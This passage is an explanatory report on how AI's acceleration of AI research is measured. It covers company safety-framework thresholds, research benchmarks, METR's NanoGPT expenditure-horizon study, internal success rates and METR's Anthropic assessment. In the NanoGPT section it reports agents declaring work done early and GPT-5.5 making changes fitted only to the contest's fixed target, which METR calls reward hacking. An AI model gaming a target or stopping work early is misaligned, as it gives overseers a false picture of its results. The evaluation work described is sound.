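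Agents that try more ideas need more computing power to test them, and some improvements are expensive to verify. METR points out that a company may not find out whether a new training method works in a frontier model until it has spent millions of dollars on the training run. If agents produce many promising ideas, access to computing power could become the new bottleneck.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that such limits have not yet stopped progress from speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that statement, so outsiders can't tell which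 bottlenecks METR considered.

### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that lists dangerous abilities and the precautions the company will take if a model acquires them. All three frameworks include the ability to speed up AI research. Faster research leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next one, and anyone who stole a model with this ability could use it to catch up in AI development.

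The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels. A model counts as High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It counts as Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI develop new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI requires stronger security at the High level and committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

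Google DeepMind's framework of the same year also has two levels. The first covers models that substantially speed up AI progress compared with the past. The second covers models that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Google recommends tighter protection against theft for models at the second level.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring what happens inside its own AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. After METR's assessment in November, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is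 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea of what these thresholds require. To double the pace of research, AI has to speed up at least half of the work, even if it does that half instantly. If it does its share ten times as fast, the share has to be about 56%. For OpenAI's fivefold pace, the shares are 80% and 89%. The real requirements are probably higher, because some AI progress comes from training on more chips, which coding agents don't directly provide.

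A company can measure its pace of progress only after the new models exist, which is late to start improving security. Tests of research ability could give an earlier warning.

### RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench

METR released RE-Bench in 2024 to find out whether agents could replace AI researchers. It has seven research tasks, such as making a training script run faster or using experiments on small models to choose the best settings for a large one. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts at the tasks, generally eight hours long, with the same resources as the agents. The starting solution to each task scores 0 and METR's reference solution scores 1. For example, if the starting script takes 10 minutes and the reference solution takes 4, a 7-minute version scores 0.5 on a linear scale.

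With two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. An agent could spend its 32 hours on sixteen two-hour attempts and keep the best one, which worked better than one long attempt. Agents wrote and tested solutions much faster than people but gained less from extra time.

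OpenAI's MLE-bench, also from 2024, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The agent gets the data and submits predictions, and its score determines where it would have placed among the original competitors. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, scored well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. Using past competitions provides thousands of human results cheaply, but the comparison isn't very fair. Many of the competitions were years old, so the agent could use methods that the competitors didn't have, and it may have seen winning solutions in training.

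PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to research. An agent has to reproduce the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code itself. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors on rubrics that divide the work into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model grades the result. The best agent met 21.0% of the requirements by weight. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning doctorates reached 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 reached 26.6%. Here too, the agent led at first and then fell behind.

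The models in these comparisons are now about two years old, so the human lead is weak evidence about current models. Companies still use tests of this kind. METR notes that the reports on GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview state whether the model reached a score that takes people a certain number of hours. But a yes or no doesn't show how far above or below that score the model came, and often leaves out what the attempt cost. METR also thinks an agent could do well on textbook problems and still be unable to improve a program that experts have spent years refining.

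### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent makes as much progress on a problem as people would with the same money. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure relies on the pattern in RE-Bench and PaperBench, where agents improved quickly and then levelled off.

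METR ran one such test on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest whose record-holders it interviewed. Contestants race to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips to a loss of 3.28 on text it hasn't seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 3.28 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens, since e^3.28 is about 27. Contestants may change almost anything about the training except the target and the hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps.

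The contest is a much better test of research than a made-up exercise, because people have already found the obvious improvements. At least one invention from it, Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters, is now widely used. However, frontier models are far larger than the contest's, and an improvement that helps a two-minute training run may not help one that lasts months.

#### What people spend on a 1% gain

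To calculate the horizon, METR needed to know how much the same progress costs when people make it. The two contestants estimated that six of their records took about 140 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind every record from the code and related discussion. Its estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, but its total for the six known records was well below the contestants' total. To correct for this, METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58, giving about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

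The two estimates agree largely because METR used one to correct the other, so their agreement shouldn't add much confidence. The real cost could well be higher, because METR left out about 500 hours that one contestant reported spending over the year thinking and talking about the contest. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours add 28 hours to each, which would raise the cost of a 1% gain to nearly $5,000 if the other figures stayed the same.

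#### What the agents achieved

METR had six models work alone on the program as it stood in March 2026, when training took 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own tokens and on 32 H100 chips for experiments. Agents tend to declare their work finished early, so the harness prompted them to continue.

Training times vary a little from run to run, so a useless change can look like an improvement. If chance moves the measured time by about 0.3%, an agent that tries 100 useless changes will typically find one that looks 0.75% faster. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the program. To check for this, METR ran every claimed improvement at least 40 more times. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, no improvement remained after this check, so their horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300.

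Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. It gained about 1.3% for that money, the same as people would. By the end of its run it had gained about 1.5%, whereas people could expect to gain 4% for $10,000. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300.

A company can save more by stopping an agent before its spending reaches the horizon. Suppose an agent with a horizon of $3,300 gets the first 1% for $1,000 and needs another $2,300 for the next 0.32%, which people would do for $800. The company should stop the agent after $1,000, when it has saved $1,500 compared with paying people for the same 1%. METR calls this amount the cost saving, and considers it closer to an agent's economic value than the horizon is, but harder to estimate.

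Running the agent a second time wouldn't double the gain either. METR compares research to picking apples, with an agent that can reach only the lower branches. It picks those apples faster and more cheaply than a person, but leaves none for a second agent. On this view, an agent also achieves less if other agents have already worked on the problem, as they had on NanoGPT. As of April, METR (2026) had counted four recent NanoGPT records by AI agents, at least one of which came before METR's starting point.

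#### How much the result depends on the assumptions

METR recalculated the two best horizons for a lower and a higher cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon of Opus 4.8 changes by a factor of 120 depending on the assumed cost of human work, and at the lowest cost GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead. METR argues that the agent's gain at the crossing point should be more stable than the dollar figure. This holds in the lower half of the table, where the gain for Opus 4.8 only goes from 1.3% to 1.4% because its progress had almost stopped. But if people cost $1,000 per 1% gain, they overtake Opus 4.8 when it has gained only 0.12%. The total gain of 1.5% from a full run is a more robust result than any of the horizons because it doesn't depend on what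 people cost.

The agents also spent a much larger share of their money on experiments than people did. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. The two human contestants set 25 records between them and spent $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing. That is roughly $280 of computing per record, compared with about $3,600 of their time. METR attributes the difference partly to its own harness, which kept all 32 chips available to the agent throughout. A better harness would make the agents cheaper, but METR doesn't expect it to raise their final gain much.

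#### What the maintainer thought of the changes

METR showed the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to the contest's maintainer, who estimated that about 70% of the ideas were worth merging. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which leaves gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The published horizons aren't adjusted for this.

The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips. GPT-5.5 looked at how long each step of training took, found that preparing the data was causing delays, and removed unnecessary copying. Human contestants often make improvements of this kind. Opus 4.8 got most of its accepted gain by giving more of the training to the final stage, in which the model being trained reads longer passages. This cut the number of steps needed to reach the target by about 60.

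The maintainer rejected other changes as too closely fitted to the contest's target. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating a large part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the 3.28 target. This saves time only when the target loss is fixed in advance, and a company training a real model has no such target. METR regards such changes as a special case of reward hacking, although the maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable. Most of the agents' work was adjusting settings, which the maintainer described as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

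By mid-2026, agents working alone could make small but real improvements to a program that experts had already refined, though these were tiny compared with the estimated $250,000 of human work in the contest. METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which came out around the same time, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR's figure rose from $0 for GPT-5 to $2,300 for GPT-5.5 in less than a year, so it may be much higher for current models. If an agent's progress no longer levelled off before people's, the two curves would never cross and the agent would have no horizon. METR says that if this became true across frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

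### People and agents together

Researchers can supply the ideas and let an agent test them, which should work better than either working alone if the researchers know when to rely on the agent. In METR's first trial with open-source developers, participants were slower with AI, which suggests that people don't always know when to rely on it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a method for measuring how well people do research when working with AI models. Every participant had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run as fast as possible. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

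In METR's second developer trial, people refused to work without AI or held back tasks, which spoiled the results. The pilot avoids this problem because everyone had AI and nobody chose the task. It therefore shows only the benefit of replacing one model with another, not how much either helps compared with no AI. Making a script faster also suits agents, since they can time it to see at once whether a change has worked. If such work took up 60% of a research project and the rest stayed the same, doing it 1.8 times as fast would speed up the project by a factor of about 1.4.

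### Optimisation and judgement

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tested current public models on a wider range of research work. On coding and optimisation tasks, where the agent tries to improve a number such as running time, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

This is consistent with the 1.5% gain on NanoGPT, though it looks much more impressive. The newer tests include stronger models, and the people in them were probably new to the problem, as METR's testers usually are, whereas NanoGPT's record-holders had worked on one program for months. An agent can match a skilled newcomer on a new problem, where many improvements are easy to find, and still add very little to a program that specialists have left little room to improve. AI companies have both kinds of problem, since new experiments need new code that nobody has optimised, while their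 main training programs are probably more like NanoGPT.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing an evaluation is ordinary work for an AI researcher and includes a lot of coding, but the hard part is choosing something worth measuring and foreseeing how a model could score well without the ability being tested. Grading philosophy is further from AI research. Like choosing between research ideas, it has no answer that a program can check, though someone can be good at one and poor at the other.

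Accounts differ on how badly the models did at designing evaluations. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff didn't consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If the bar is usefulness, these statements can hardly both be true of the same designs, unless "borderline" means that the staff would still not use them. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the reported lack of useful designs doesn't mean that models have made no progress.

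It is much harder to say how fast the models are improving. METR can rerun an optimisation task dozens of times and score the results by timing them, but a researcher has to read and judge each proposed evaluation. Researchers may also raise their standards as the proposals get better, which would hide some of the progress. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

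## Records from inside AI companies

An AI company can study the work its researchers give to agents, whereas evaluators have to invent research tasks or borrow them from contests. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published success rates for such work, Google published a similar chart, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. The tasks in these records matter to the people who set them, and much of the work is in code that outsiders have never seen. But nobody timed a person doing the same tasks, and each company decided what to publish.

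### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI's first report, from 6 September, covers January to July. An AI agent classified researchers' sessions with coding agents by whether the coding agent had done what the researcher asked. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

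Leaving out uncertain sessions can change the result. Suppose the classifier labels 100 sessions as 40 successes, 45 failures and 15 uncertain. Excluding the uncertain sessions gives a success rate of 40/85, or 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 55%. Unclear outcomes are common in research, such as when an experiment runs properly but its result is inconclusive.

An agent could also succeed with help. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours included at least one human intervention. The second report, published on 18 November, gives estimated success rates for agents working on their own. OpenAI found that these had at least doubled since March:

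| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The effect could be large, because agents in the same report succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving. For example, if researchers first delegated 20 monitoring tasks and 80 inference tasks, and later 60 and 40, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

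OpenAI's September data show a shift in roughly this direction. In January, agents spent more tokens on research and infrastructure code than on anything else. By August that work had grown, but so had monitoring and technical help, both notably, and agents are good at both. But researchers had also started to delegate more ambitious tasks, which would lower the success rate. Better models probably account for much of the rise in success rate, since scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives every model the same tasks, also rose steeply from the May models to the September models.

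### Good at monitoring, poor at serving code

The November report breaks success down by type of work. Some of the figures below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories that may overlap with the narrower ones.

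| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, and serving means delivering those answers to users. Code for both has to be fast as well as correct, and it often runs on many machines at once. Models' difficulty with this work is consistent with their poor results on RepoEviQA's questions about concurrency.

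These records support the claim about system comprehension better than the claim about coding. Writing code is at the bottom of the table, but would be expected near the top if coding in general were the agents' strong point. The two types of work at the top, monitoring training runs and answering technical questions, depend more on system comprehension. An agent monitoring a run has to read logs and measurements and notice when something has gone wrong, and many technical questions are about how the company's own systems behave.

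However, the rates may not be comparable. Watching a run might take a person a few minutes every hour, while a change to the serving code might take days. Mistakes in code are also easier to spot, because a program may crash, whereas a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one, as RepoProbe showed. Some wrong answers may therefore have been counted as successes, which would make the 72% for technical questions too high.

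There is also no human baseline, and an experienced engineer given the same short request, with no chance to ask questions, would sometimes fail too. Every category comes from AI research, so the table can't show whether models are worse at coding than at law or medicine. It does show that agents can be reliable at one kind of technical work and fail three times out of four at another, a difference that a single figure for "coding" hides.

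Researchers still use the agents heavily. In October, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices. They ran for a combined 46 hours or so per researcher per day, up from about 4 in May, according to iXBT and Infobae. An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using if its failures are quick to detect. For example, if it completes a three-hour task 46% of the time and the researcher needs 20 minutes to check each attempt, it saves about an hour per attempt on average. It saves less if mistakes are hard to find, and TechRadar notes that work that appears complete can need substantial correction.

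In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer paired with a model from 2024. OpenAI's safety framework defines its High level by a similar comparison, but 28 opinions are a small basis for deciding whether a model has reached it. Agents have contributed less to the ideas behind new models. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights.

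### Minutes at work and hours on METR's tests

Inside OpenAI, models succeed at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, although their generation has time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's tests. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that this gap makes METR's chart badly misleading about real work. By Naam's calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The highest 80% horizon on METR's earlier chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The Google figure comes from a chart covering a single period, which Google DeepMind released with Gemini 4 Argon.

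Naam puts the gap at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Multiplying these by OpenAI's 16 minutes and Google's nine gives benchmark horizons of nearly nine hours and just over six. Both are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR. The extrapolation assumes that five more points double the horizon, and it gives much longer horizons for the newest models than METR has reported. If the 27-hour models have curves as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's, their 80% horizon is about two and a half hours, which is nine times OpenAI's figure and 17 times Google's.

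A ninefold gap is still large, but differences in measurement could explain much or all of it. METR times people who are new to a project. OpenAI estimates the times instead, and if it assumes someone who knows the company's code, its estimates will be much shorter for the same task. Naam allows for a tenfold difference between specialists and generally skilled programmers, which could account for the whole gap. But we don't know what kind of person OpenAI assumes, and its estimates may be wrong, as Epoch AI's widely differing estimates for Codex suggest.

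The workplace figures also include tasks that nobody could complete as given. Suppose 15% of assignments are too vague or fail because of a broken tool. Even a perfect agent would succeed 85% of the time, and an agent would need to complete 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, raising the required success rate from 80% to 94% reduces the task length an agent can handle to about a tenth. The length at 50% success would fall by less than half. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for such problems, but describes no adjustment to Google's.

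Researchers' choice of which tasks to give agents probably matters most for short tasks. A researcher who can rename a variable in ten seconds has little reason to ask an agent to do it. The short tasks that agents do get may therefore be unusually awkward, while METR's shortest tasks include many simple steps. The same agent would then succeed less often on short tasks at work than on METR's.

Naam also argues that progress at work has been much slower than the forecasts. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. The table below fits METR's type of curve to the two rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale:

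| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time doubled about every five months, not far from the 3.6 months METR found on its own tasks. The length at 80% hardly changed, which fits Naam's claim. But estimating the 80% length requires extending the curve far below the two-hour tasks it is based on, and the estimate agrees with Naam's adjusted figure partly by luck. If the pattern is real, agents have become able to complete much longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones. METR saw something similar with Opus 4.5, which set a record for the 50% horizon but not for the 80% horizon.

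Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of work at a company. The comparison is much weaker evidence that METR measured the models' abilities wrongly, because the two sets of figures differ in whose time they measure, which tasks they include and what counts as success. A company could settle much of this by having its own engineers attempt a random sample of the delegated tasks, with the same instructions the agents received.

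### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A company's agents can complete more tasks without its models improving any faster. METR's assessment at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, looked for a change in the speed of progress. According to thezvi, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, figures on code and agent spending, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

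METR concluded that, as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its models' scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

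Unreleased models contribute to that result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR got a higher figure by adding newer internal models. A steeper line also means faster progress only if each step on the index represents the same amount of progress, and Gregory Lewis disputes that this is true of these indices. METR warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would make the speed-up look too large. The estimate could also be too small, because some growth rates had recently risen again.

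Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. Earlier in the year, in a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had made similar objections to a staff survey, including its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Even if the poll answers were accurate, the company's overall pace might only have doubled, which is what the bottleneck formula gives if 55% of the work becomes 12 times as fast.

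Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

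That is a plausible reason to withhold the details, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes donations and no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. METR has also contradicted Anthropic in public. After reviewing public and private versions of the company's August risk report, it said the public version understated the acceleration.

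### AI or money?

METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, although it considers that share very uncertain. If both estimates are right, the pace rose from 1 to 2, with AI contributing 0.8 of the increase and everything else 0.2. The pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). With METR's lower and upper figures of 1.3 and 3 for the pace, and the same 80%, the result ranges from 1.2 to 2.1.

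This arithmetic helps explain why people disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold in its safety framework, which is two years of progress in one. The claim that it has is based on the fact that models now improve about twice as fast as they did a year earlier. In August, Anthropic instead compared its research speed with what it would be without AI, and said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). On METR's central figures, that could still have been true in October. But progress before October 2025 already included some help from AI, so AI's full effect may be larger than 1.7.

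Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is redacted. According to 80,000 Hours, METR concluded that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

Naam summarises an alternative explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR's finding on training compute, because a company can also spend money on experiments, data and staff. In the growth model METR uses, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress, whether the effort comes from people, chips or agents.

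The two explanations also overlap. When a company spends $2,400 a day on one researcher's agents, it is both spending more and using more AI. Imas and Garicano's analysis is a good reason to doubt METR's 80%, but it doesn't estimate how much of the gain came from AI. A direct test would take agents away from some teams, let those teams spend the same money on other things, and compare their progress with that of teams that kept their agents. OpenAI has only asked its staff to imagine losing their agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. When asked separately about staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team. Those answers suggest that agents are worth a lot to researchers, but they have the same weakness as Anthropic's Slack polls.

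### Predicting OpenAI's own code

OpenAI also tracks progress internally by measuring how well its models predict text after pretraining, which doesn't require judging tasks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of these measurements in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

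Suppose the snapshot contained a line from the clinic's email code that begins `date = to_local(`. The model reads what comes before each token and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Only the probability of the token that actually comes next counts:

| Next token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| `date` | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| `=` | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| `to_local` | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| `(` | 0.8 | 0.22 |

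The average of the last column, 0.83, is the log-perplexity, the same quantity as the loss in the NanoGPT contest. Perplexity is e^0.83, or about 2.3, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Most of this uncertainty comes from `to_local`. A model that inferred from the surrounding code that times need converting, and that the project has a function for it, might give that token a probability of 0.5, which would lower the log-perplexity to 0.43. Predicting code well therefore takes some system comprehension, along with a lot of knowledge about punctuation and common names.

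On OpenAI's snapshot, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8. Pachocki reports that when OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits for this measure and not go beyond them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Pachocki chose code as the main yardstick for general intelligence because OpenAI relies on it most to track pretraining. This choice fits the view that coding is central, but it is only slight evidence because it comes from one company.

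The perplexity record is an incomplete measure of coding ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. By Lee's figures, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about six hours over the same period. Nearly all of that improvement must have come from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, including training models to reason step by step before answering. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity.

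According to thezvi, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's chart shows a steep acceleration in 2026. The change looks sharper because it follows several nearly flat years. But a faster fall at a lower level is still remarkable, because Pachocki expects progress on this measure to slow as models approach the limit of how predictable the code is.

Part of the flat stretch may come from a change in measurement. OpenAI switched to a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, after GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the record corrects for this. In the clinic's line, the values of −ln p add up to 3.32 over four tokens, an average of 0.83. If another tokenizer cut the same line into three tokens with the same total, the average would rise to 1.11, although the model predicted the line equally well. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing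 by the number of bytes rather than tokens, so that scores are comparable across tokenizers. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that the amount of test data is small.

The acceleration, whatever its exact size, is weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, because OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term investment in research and computing power and only a smaller part to automation. However, OpenAI reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

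Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A limit based on perplexity alone would also not cover gains companies make after pretraining. A company that had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's perplexity could still have built something close to GPT-5.2, whose time horizon was about 90 times as long as GPT-4's.
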